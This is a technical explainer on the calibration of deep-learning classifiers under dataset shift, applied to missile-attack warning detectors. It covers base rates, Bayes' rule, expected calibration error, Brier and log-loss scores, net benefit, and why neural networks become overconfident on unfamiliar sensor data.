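# Calibration of deep-learning classifiers under dataset shift, and what it means for missile-attack detectors

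## What an attack detector reports and what a calibrated probability is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 90 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 90 percent should be correct. Deep neural networks, the many-layered statistical models that now do most image and signal recognition, often produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. This error tends to grow under dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to train and calibrate a model and the data it processes in use.

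An attack detector is software that takes sensor data and reports how likely it is that someone has launched a missile or begun an attack. This is a difficult use for a deep-learning classifier because most of the events that reach it are false alarms, its satellites and radars change over the years, and nobody can supply it with recordings of the large nuclear attack it is meant to recognise. A duty officer who sees "97 percent" on a screen needs to know which event the figure refers to, and whether that event has happened about 97 times in 100 when the detector has reported similar figures.

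### One track through the warning chain

SI 534-16 is a detailed public account of how the United States turns a sensor reading into a warning. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued the 111-page instruction in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the institute's director, Hayes (2026), cautions that a newer version may have replaced it but judges that the main design still holds. Some of the equipment is no longer in use, since the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, heat-sensing spacecraft of a type first launched in 1970, in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

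Suppose an infrared satellite registers a patch of heat that brightens and moves. The sensor system passes it on as a track, meaning one candidate event, real or false. Strategic Command defines detection, the first step, as picking out a missile launch or nuclear detonation from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. When noise looks enough like a launch, the sensor system or its operator may send out a notification. Strategic Command treats the balance between catching launches and issuing such anomalous reports as adjustable, but adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". In engineering terms, the adjustment moves a threshold, and lowering it means fewer missed launches but more false reports.

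The next step, discrimination, uses a missile event's azimuth, location and other characteristics to determine whether it threatens American interests. A missile threat is any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, national security interests or allies. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category, and all other missile events are non-threat events. In the notification step, command centres receive the results by computer or voice. Human commanders then assess the attack. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, is responsible for attacks on North America, and regional commanders are responsible for attacks in their own areas. Strategic Command steps in if they cannot make the assessment.

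A separate rule governs theatre warning, which alerts forces in a region to shorter-range ballistic missiles. Because these missiles arrive so soon, theatre commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which means reporting as fast as possible and accepting more false reports. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. The terms for mistakes reflect the same priority. An operator who reports something that did not happen has made a "false report" and must cancel it, while failing to release a valid report counts as "mission failure".

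Strategic warning, by contrast, is supposed to be "unambiguous", a word that recurs throughout the instruction. Hayes thinks this expectation is often misleading, because real information is usually degraded. Reporting a probability is one way to preserve that ambiguity when passing a warning upward. It also works well when the same satellites serve both systems, because each user can set a different threshold. A theatre commander might send troops to shelter at 5 percent, which means about 20 alarms for each real missile, while an officer advising on nuclear retaliation would require a much higher probability. But if tracks marked 5 percent are real only 0.5 percent of the time, the troops will run for shelter about 200 times for each real missile, instead of the 20 the commander accepted.

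### Three probabilities

A percentage on a warning display could refer to three different events. One is that the track is a real launch, which is the question of detection. Another is that the launch threatens the country, which is the question of discrimination. The last is that an attack is under way, which is what the commander must assess. They are linked by multiplication:

P(attack) = P(real launch) × P(threat, given a real launch) × P(attack, given a threatening launch)

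In a hypothetical example, a track is 95 percent likely to be a real launch. If one real launch in 50 threatens the defended area, the probability of a threatening launch is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 percent. If one in ten of those is a deliberate attack and the rest are tests or misfires, the probability of an attack is about 0.2 percent. Anyone who reads the 95 percent as the probability of an attack overstates it by a factor of 500, even if the detector is perfectly calibrated.

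Hayes, citing 1985 work from the Naval Postgraduate School, notes that only six of the events that officers conferred about as possible threats in that period led to a threat assessment conference, the next level of alarm.

Identifying an attack also requires considering tracks together. Ten tracks, each 50 percent likely to be real, give a 99.9 percent chance that at least one is real, provided that their errors are independent. If a single burst of glare could have produced all ten, so that they are either all real or all false, the chance stays near 50 percent. A classifier that judges tracks one at a time therefore only detects possible missiles. Judging whether an attack is under way requires further evidence about direction, numbers and political context.

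### How rare a real launch is

The base rate is the share of tracks that are real before anyone looks at the signal. According to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force announcement (Sodders, 2023), personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That makes the base rate 1 in 1,201, or 0.083 percent, and implies between five and six real events a month. Kane had already given the same figures in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, when the contest's winners were announced in 2022.

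Other official counts are very different. Grim, in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, quotes a Space Force general in July 2025 on thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events over two years, which is closer to one in ten. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in one quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, and even six is more than the 2023 ratio implies for a month. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East explain part of the difference. A base rate is meaningful only when its unit is defined, and more of the difference probably comes from speakers counting different things, such as raw tracks that software drops within seconds or events that an operator has looked at.

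The contest's winning idea was a machine-learning filter that compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and labels the track real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding a real one. The strength of the evidence that it keeps real tracks depends on how many the study included, which the Space Force did not publish. If the mix of real and false tracks matched the operational one, about 83 were real, and zero misses in 83 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.5 percent.

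Northrop Grumman built the filter for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the successor to the Defense Support Program. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it handles tracks from the satellites in geosynchronous orbit. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that doubtful tracks would still go to a human operator and that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. He also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so improving a satellite can by itself lower the base rate.

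The Space Force planned to accept the filter into operations by early 2025, but neither it nor Northrop appears to have announced that this happened. The Space Force did announce that on 23 September 2025 it accepted new ground software for the infrared satellites, under a programme called FORGE. The developer, SciTec, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" in *Space Force Operationally Accepts SciTec's Revolutionary Missile Warning System* (2025). In the Space Force's own two accounts, Space Systems Command, which bought the software, and Space Operations Command, which uses it, praise its speed and accuracy but do not mention machine learning. Going by the contractor's statement, some machine learning probably does process American missile-warning data in 2026, but there is no public description of what it decides or whether it outputs a probability.

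In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was seeking software to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile threats into "confidence-scored alerts" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The alerts would go to human analysts or feed automated workflows, ideally within two seconds. The requirements Peck lists cover speed, throughput and accuracy, but not whether alerts scored 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

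### From signal to probability

A neural network first computes such a score as a logit, which can be any number from minus infinity to plus infinity. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the track is real and 1−p is the probability that it is false. The software converts a logit z into a probability by computing 1/(1+e^(−z)).

| Probability that the track is real | Odds, real to false | Log-odds |
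|---|---|---|
| 0.083% | 1 to 1,200 | −7.09 |
| 0.41% | 1 to 240 | −5.48 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

A track's place in this table depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed signal if the launch is real, divided by its probability if the launch is false. If 80 percent of real launches and 4 percent of false tracks show a steady climb in altitude, a steady climb has a likelihood ratio of 20.

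Bayes' rule joins them. Write x for the signal. The probability of a real launch given x is P(x | real) × P(real) / P(x), and the probability of a false track given x is P(x | false) × P(false) / P(x). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(x) and leaves

P(real | x) / P(false | x) = [P(x | real) / P(x | false)] × [P(real) / P(false)]

The bracket on the left is the likelihood ratio and the one on the right is the base-rate odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

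log-odds = log likelihood ratio + log base-rate odds

In the study, for example, the Space Force filter passed every real track and a fifth of the false ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. This adds 1.61 to the prior log-odds of −7.09, giving −5.48, and raises the probability that a given track is real from 0.083 percent to 0.41 percent. To reach 90 percent from the original base rate, the combined evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 9 × 1,200, or 10,800.

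The probability also depends heavily on the base rate. If one track in 1,201 is real, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes a track 45 percent likely to be real. If one in ten is real, the same signal makes it 99 percent likely. A network learns the base rate implicitly from its training data. Engineers often add extra rare cases to a training set, and a network trained on equal numbers of real and false tracks learns base-rate odds of 1 to 1, so it would give 99.9 percent for the same signal. That probability would be badly wrong in service even if the network had learned the likelihood ratio exactly.

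### Why infrared and radar both count

American practice requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile's echo later in its flight. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared camera, and a radar's computer can develop a fault, but neither problem would cause a false detection by the other sensor.

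When two sensors' errors have separate causes, their evidence adds in log-odds. Suppose the infrared signal and the radar signal each have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the starting probability is 1 in 1,201. The infrared signal alone raises the probability to 45 percent. With radar, the log-odds become −7.09 + 6.91 + 6.91, or 6.73, and the probability is 99.9 percent. The addition is valid only if, for a given false track, the cause of one sensor's error does not make an error by the other more likely. A second infrared satellite that views the same spot from another angle, which Strategic Command calls stereo coverage, helps to locate a missile but can make the same errors as the first, so its evidence adds less.

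Software that merges all the sensor data into one score can hide this difference. Richter and Tom make this point about China in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Military researchers there hope that machine learning on fused data will reduce false alarms without slowing the response. Richter and Tom argue that a fused verdict makes it harder to trace a detection back to separate sensors, and that operators short of time may rely on one high-confidence number instead of two independent confirmations. They acknowledge that fusion has advantages, such as reducing noise and keeping the system working when one sensor fails, but suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be a sign that independent confirmation is still in place. Reporting a likelihood ratio for each sensor type also lets an operator see whether a probability of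 99.9 percent rests on two sources or on one very confident one.

### Calibrated, overconfident, useless

A detector is calibrated if, for every probability p it reports, a fraction p of the tracks given that probability are real launches. Suppose it gives 200 tracks a probability of 90 percent. If about 180 are real launches, it is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are, the true rate is 60 percent and the detector is overconfident, meaning its probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify.

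Overconfidence also occurs at low probabilities, where it is harder to notice. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.01 percent to each of 50,000 tracks, about five of them should be real launches. If 50 are real, launches are ten times as frequent as the detector reported, and a filter that discards low-probability tracks would discard all 50. For strategic warning, the more frightening error is a false alarm scored at 99 percent, but for troops under short-range missile attack it is a real launch scored at 0.01 percent.

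Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. Consider a forecaster that ignores the signal and assigns 0.083 percent to every track. Over a month of 6,500 tracks, it predicts between five and six real launches, and about that many occur. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives a missile and a sunlit cloud the same probability. In the sum above, its log likelihood ratio is always zero. A detector that gives 60 percent to every real launch and 40 percent to every false track separates the two without error but is badly calibrated. An engineer can repair it by replacing 60 with 100 and 40 with 0, but no relabelling of the forecaster's single number can separate missiles from clouds.

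## How to measure calibration when most alarms are false

To measure calibration, engineers compare the probabilities a detector gave with what the tracks turned out to be. Suppose a test set has 120,100 tracks, of which 100 are real launches. This matches the ratio the Space Force reported, 1,200 false tracks to each real one. For simplicity, suppose also that the detector gives only four different probabilities.

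| Stated probability | Tracks | Launches expected | Real launches | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 119,800 | 12 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 | 10% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 60 | 60% |

The expected number of launches in each row is the number of tracks times the stated probability. Nearly all the tracks are in the first row, where the detector is right to within two launches. In the other rows it is badly overconfident. For example, 40 of the 100 tracks it scored at 95 percent were false.

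### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here the last three points fall well below it, at 10, 30 and 60 percent. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) traces the diagram to work that Murphy and Winkler published in 1977.

Real detectors give thousands of different probabilities, so someone has to group them, and the calibration plot changes with the grouping. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposes a method that removes this choice. The software sorts the tracks by stated probability and starts with each track as its own group, with an observed rate of 0 or 1. Wherever a group has a lower observed rate than the group before it, the software merges the two, repeating this until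 the rates never fall. The method assumes that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower true rate.

On ordinary probability axes, 119,800 of the 120,100 tracks would fall on one dot in the corner. Log-odds axes work better for warning data because they put 0.01 percent at −9.2 and 1 percent at −4.6, far enough apart to make an error of that size visible.

### Expected calibration error

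Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The usual recipe sorts the predictions into 15 bins of equal width and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed rate, weighting each bin by its number of tracks:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated probability in bin b − observed rate in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of tracks in bin b and N is the total number of tracks. In the example, multiplying each bin's gap by its n_b gives the difference between expected and real launches in that bin. These differences are 2, 15, 20 and 35, which add up to 72, and 72/120,100 is 0.0006.

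That ECE is very low by ordinary standards. The median calibration error of the 176 two-class classifiers in the *V-ECE* benchmark (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was 0.012, twenty times as large. But a detector that gives every track a probability of zero does almost as well. Its ECE equals the base rate, 100/120,100, or 0.0008, and it misses every missile. The first row of the table has 99.75 percent of the weight, so ECE over the whole stream mostly measures how well the detector is calibrated on tracks that raised no concern.

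Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, described the same effect in image classifiers with many categories, where most probabilities are tiny and pull the calibration error toward zero. One remedy they gave was to count only predictions above a cut-off such as 0.01 or 0.001. A cut-off of 0.1 leaves 300 tracks in the example and raises its ECE from 0.0006 to 70/300, or 0.23.

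Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 40 percentage points, in the 70 percent bin. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as another widely used measure. Adding well-calibrated tracks to other bins lowers ECE but not maximum calibration error. However, the maximum can depend on a bin that holds only a handful of tracks.

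Many published ECE figures are also computed on the wrong probability for this purpose. Image researchers usually score only the top class, the one the classifier gives the highest probability. For a warning detector, the top class is almost always "false track", so a track with a 0.01 percent chance of being real counts as a 99.99 percent confident prediction that it is false. With 15 bins, the 119,800 quiet tracks share the highest bin with the 100 tracks scored at 95 percent real. Average confidence in that bin is 99.99 percent and accuracy is 99.96 percent, so calibration looks excellent although 40 of the 100 alarms were false. Engineers should measure calibration on the probability of the attack class alone. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical data, similarly computes ECE on the positive class.

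### Why ECE depends on bins and sample size

Around 2019, researchers began to find that ECE could be wrong in either direction. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) showed why it can be too low. Suppose a detector assigns a 92 percent probability of being real to 50 tracks that are all real, and 98 percent to 50 tracks of which 45 are real. If all 100 tracks share a bin, the average stated probability and the observed rate are both 95 percent, so the gap is zero, although the detector is off by 8 points on each group. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can never overstate the true error, and they constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, a network's error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice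 that.

With little data, ECE tends to overstate miscalibration instead. If ten tracks each have a true probability of 50 percent, the share that turn out real will differ from 50 percent by about 12 points on average, through luck alone, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 predictions each, and ECE was consistently large. The bias was worst for the best-calibrated models. This bias also makes it unsafe to compare the ECE of an old sensor that has thousands of labelled tracks with that of a new one that has a few hundred.

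Roelofs and colleagues recommended bins with equal numbers of predictions, and as many bins as possible while the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next. For ten image networks, this version of ECE led to the same choice of recalibration method as their best estimate of the true error seven times, against three for the standard ECE. But equal-count bins do not suit a raw stream of tracks. With 15 such bins, the top bin in the example would hold about 8,000 tracks. The 300 important ones would be averaged with the rest, and the bin would show a mean stated probability of 2.0 percent against 1.1 percent observed. Engineers should apply the cut-off before forming the bins.

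According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the error of a binned estimate shrinks as the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many tracks.

Berta and colleagues' method uses no bins. It fits a correction to the stated probabilities on one part of the data and measures how much the correction improves the score on the rest. If no correction helps, the method detects no miscalibration. In their tests, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and scoring overstated the average gap in 69 to 98 percent of trials, while versions that used separate data did so in 13 to 34 percent. For two-class problems, the default version only matched ordinary ECE with equal-count bins. Its greater advantage here is that it can report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

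### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the lowest expected penalty by stating q, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the stated probability for track i, and y_i is 1 if the track is real and 0 if it is false. If the true probability is q and the detector gives p, the expected penalty is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which simplifies to (p−q)² + q(1−q). The detector cannot affect the second part, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

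ECE lacks this property, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that uninformative models can trivially minimise it. Giving every track the base rate yields an ECE of zero, lower than the example's 0.0006, but a worse Brier score, 0.00083 against the example's 0.00066.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed rate, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed rate and the base rate, and it is high when the detector separates missiles from clouds. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the data. The split is exact when all the tracks in a group have the same stated probability. In the example, with each term multiplied by 120,100 to make the numbers readable, reliability minus resolution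 plus uncertainty is 21.75 − 41.92 + 99.92 = 79.75. Correcting the four stated probabilities would remove the 21.75 and leave 58.00.

On the whole stream, the raw Brier score is as uninformative as ECE, since the detector that assigns zero probability to every track scores 0.0008. The scaled Brier score is more useful. It is one minus the ratio of the detector's Brier score to that of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, so 0 means no better than that forecaster and 1 means perfect. The example scores 0.20 and would score 0.42 after correction, while the detector that always gives zero scores just under 0.

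Log loss is also strictly proper:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1−y_i) ln(1−p_i)]

A real launch adds 0.05 to the log-loss sum if the detector gave it 95 percent, 9.2 if it gave 0.01 percent, and 13.8 if it gave 0.0001 percent. The Brier penalty is almost exactly 1 in the last two cases. The example detector has a log loss of 0.0027, and the base-rate forecaster has 0.0067. The detector that always gives zero has an infinite log loss because it gave 100 real launches zero probability. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues caution in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that log loss can over-emphasise extreme probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to rare events. For missile warning it makes sense to report both scores, and to check the labels of the tracks that add most to the log loss, since a single mislabelled track can dominate it.

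### What to report instead of a whole-stream average

Recent guidance mostly comes from medicine, where events are also often rare and mistakes serious. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures. They recommend a calibration plot, a measure of how well the model ranks cases, a plot of the predicted probabilities for events and non-events, and net benefit, which weighs true alarms against false ones. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Lancet Digital Health, 2025), recommends the same list. Among guidelines from 2026, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* calls for calibration plots, with the Brier score, slope and intercept as numerical alternatives. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*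 adds the ratio of observed to expected events. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends splitting a proper score into its parts instead of using ECE.

The most direct calibration figures for a warning detector come from the tracks that someone might act on. Engineers should select these tracks by the probability the detector assigned to them, never by what they turned out to be.

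| Tracks scored above | Number | Average stated | Observed rate | Net benefit, in launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 53% | 30% | +67 |
| 50% | 150 | 87% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 95% | 60% | −300 |

Net benefit is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms times t/(1−t), where t is the threshold probability for acting. (Van Calster and colleagues also divide by the sample size, N.) Someone who acts only above 90 percent is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as detecting a real launch is good. At that threshold the detector gives 60 true alarms and 40 false ones, so its net benefit is 60 − 9 × 40 = −300. Ignoring the detector gives a net benefit of zero, so a commander with that threshold would do better to ignore it, even though its whole-stream ECE is 0.0006.

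#### The sum of the probabilities

If the probabilities are calibrated, their sum over a period should match the number of confirmed launches. In the example, the sum is 172 and there were 100 launches, a ratio of observed to expected events of 0.58. If the tracks are independent, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of Σ p(1−p), about 7 here, so the count is ten standard deviations below the sum, too far to be explained by chance.

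This check needs only a count of launches, not a label for each track, so operators can run it early on a new sensor. But a poorly calibrated detector can still pass if its probabilities are too high for some tracks and too low for others, because the errors can cancel out.

#### Slope and intercept

Engineers can detect that pattern by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated log-odds:

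log-odds of a real launch = a + b × stated log-odds

A calibrated detector has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A negative intercept usually means that the probabilities are too high overall. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

Over the whole stream, the example has a slope of 0.81 and an intercept of −1.72. Among tracks above 10 percent, the slope is 0.60 and the intercept −1.36. The slope for the whole stream is closer to 1 because it includes the quiet tracks, which the detector scored almost correctly. The second slope and intercept can also be used to correct the alarms' probabilities. A stated 95 percent has log-odds of 2.94, which become −1.36 + 0.60 × 2.94 = 0.41, or 60 percent. Reports should specify how the engineers fitted the intercept, because Van Calster and colleagues fix the slope at 1 when they estimate it, which here gives −1.74 for the whole stream.

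Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a heart-disease model developed at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In that test, the model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its probabilities were both too high and too extreme. The researchers also warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a good calibration curve, so plotting the curve is still necessary.

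#### Each sensor and scene separately

Suppose two sensors each produce 100 tracks that the detector scores at 70 percent. On the first sensor 90 are real, and on the second 50 are. Together, 140 of 200 are real, which is 70 percent, so the detector is calibrated on the combined stream. But for an officer who relies on the second sensor, half of these tracks will be false alarms instead of 30 percent. Finer bins cannot reveal the problem, because every track has the same score.

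The machine-learning literature calls this kind of error grouping loss. Removing it completely would require correct probabilities for every possible combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. Engineers can instead choose a few conditions in advance, such as the sensor, the background (sunlit cloud, ocean, land at night) and the viewing angle, and report every measure for each. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* does this for a hospital system, checking calibration by race, gender, payor, hospital type and individual hospital.

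Each figure needs a confidence interval, which engineers can get by bootstrapping. They draw tracks at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculate the measure, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If one patch of glare can produce a dozen tracks, they should draw whole episodes instead of single tracks, because treating the tracks as independent makes the interval too narrow. They should also allow for the number of conditions they test, because at least one of 20 sensor-and-scene pairs will probably look bad by chance.

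The number of real launches limits how precisely calibration can be measured. If nine of ten tracks scored at 90 percent are real, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent. Early medical guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 events, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise calibration curve. At five or six real events a month, the rate implied by the Space Force's figures, collecting 200 launches would take about three years, and collecting 200 for each sensor and scene would take far longer. For small samples, the same researchers accept reporting only the calibration intercept and slope.

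## How a change of sensor makes the probabilities wrong

A network learns to assign probabilities from data recorded by particular sensors. If engineers connect it to a different sensor, the probabilities can become wrong without any visible fault. Many networks are overconfident even on familiar data, and a new sensor adds further errors because it changes the readings the network receives or what a given reading means.

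### Why training produces overconfidence

Engineers train most classifiers by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it combines its inputs, until the log loss on labelled examples is low. If z is the logit in favour of the correct answer, one example adds ln(1 + e^(−z)) to the loss. This term shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore lower its loss further by making all its logits larger, which makes it more confident in every answer without changing any of them.

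An invented example shows what this does to calibration. A detector gives every track a logit of 3 for one answer or the other, which is a confidence of 95.3 percent. It is right on all its training tracks and on 95 percent of the held-out test tracks, so its calibration on the test tracks is almost perfect. More training then doubles every logit to 6, and the average training loss drops from 0.049 to 0.0025. The detector still gets 5 percent of the test tracks wrong, but now with 99.75 percent confidence, and its average loss on them rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

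Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. After 250 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a tenth of its value. Both the error rate and the log loss on test images fell at once. The log loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error rate fell further, from 29 to 27 percent. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the later network, whose probabilities were worse.

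A similar 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100, against 4.9 percent for a five-layer design from the 1990s. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, on text as well as images, had errors between 4 and 10 percent. One that sorted film reviews into two classes, as a detector does with tracks, had an error of 6.6 percent. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked. The weight decay result fits the explanation above, since large logits usually need large weights, but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what causes the overconfidence.

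Their result surprised them because earlier neural networks were known for good calibration. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, and neural networks were among the best calibrated before any correction. The networks learned from only 4,000 cases per problem. Their reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely, and only one of the eight problems seemed to benefit even slightly from a correction. However, the diagrams show only the best-calibrated of the many networks trained for each problem, so a typical network may have done less well.

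The trend towards worse calibration did not last either. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best calibrated were mostly recent designs, in particular vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses the convolutional filters of older image networks. These families kept their advantage after a temperature correction. They had first been trained on very large collections of images, but the size of the collection did not seem to be the reason. Versions of one older design first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had corrected calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture itself matters.

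They also tested the classifiers on images that software had blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted at five levels of severity. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption increased, though more slowly for the two new families. Within a family, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on shifted ones. Choosing a newer architecture for an attack detector is therefore reasonable. However, these experiments all used everyday images, and a synthetic blur is a much milder change than a new satellite in a different orbit.

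### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network, the ReLU network, becomes more certain as its inputs become less familiar. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Networks made of such units, with the usual linear layers between them, divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

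In the proof, multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number α moves it outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can never re-enter a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each class's logit equals a constant plus α times a slope. Unless the top classes have identical slopes, the gap between the top class and every other class grows without limit, so the network's confidence approaches 100 percent.

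In a two-class detector, for instance, the logit in the last region might be 0.5α − 3. The predicted class then has a probability of 88 percent at α = 10 and 99.9 percent at α = 20, and at α = 40 its probability differs from 1 by about four parts in 100 million. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature can slow the approach to 1 but cannot prevent it. The theorem does not determine which class the detector predicts, so it could classify a distant input as a launch or as a false track with near certainty.

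Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Sensor readings also have a maximum. To test the effect in practice, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until an ordinary network gave 99.9 percent confidence to some category. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, each of the four networks still gave more than 95 percent confidence on at least 98.7 percent of the images.

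If a new infrared sensor has a higher gain and nobody rescales its output, every reading is roughly multiplied by a constant. Careful engineers will rescale it, which removes the crudest version of the problem. They may still fail to notice when a background or flight path differs from the training data in less obvious ways.

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising any confidence on them. For a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5 to 10 percent, the lowest possible value, with no loss of accuracy. But on photographs of objects from other categories, average confidence was 76.4 percent both before and after. Tracks from a new satellite will probably resemble those photographs more than they resemble noise, so a detector with low confidence on noise may still be overconfident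 about them.

### Three kinds of sensor change

*Covariate shift* changes the mix of inputs but not the probability that a given input belongs to each class. For example, a satellite in a polar orbit will record more aurora and sunlit ice than one above the equator, although a given pattern of heat and motion may be just as likely to be a missile in either case. A network that had learned the exact probability for every input would remain calibrated. Real networks give the same score to inputs with different true probabilities, which is known as grouping loss, so a change in the mix can make their scores miscalibrated.

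Suppose a detector scores a set of tracks at 70 percent, and 90 percent of those over open ocean are real but only 50 percent of those over bright cloud are. If the two kinds are equally common, 70 percent of the set is real, so the detector is calibrated at that score. If a new orbit makes cloud tracks 80 percent of the set, only 58 percent of the set is real. Covariate shift also produces more tracks of kinds that were rare in training, for which the network's probabilities are least reliable.

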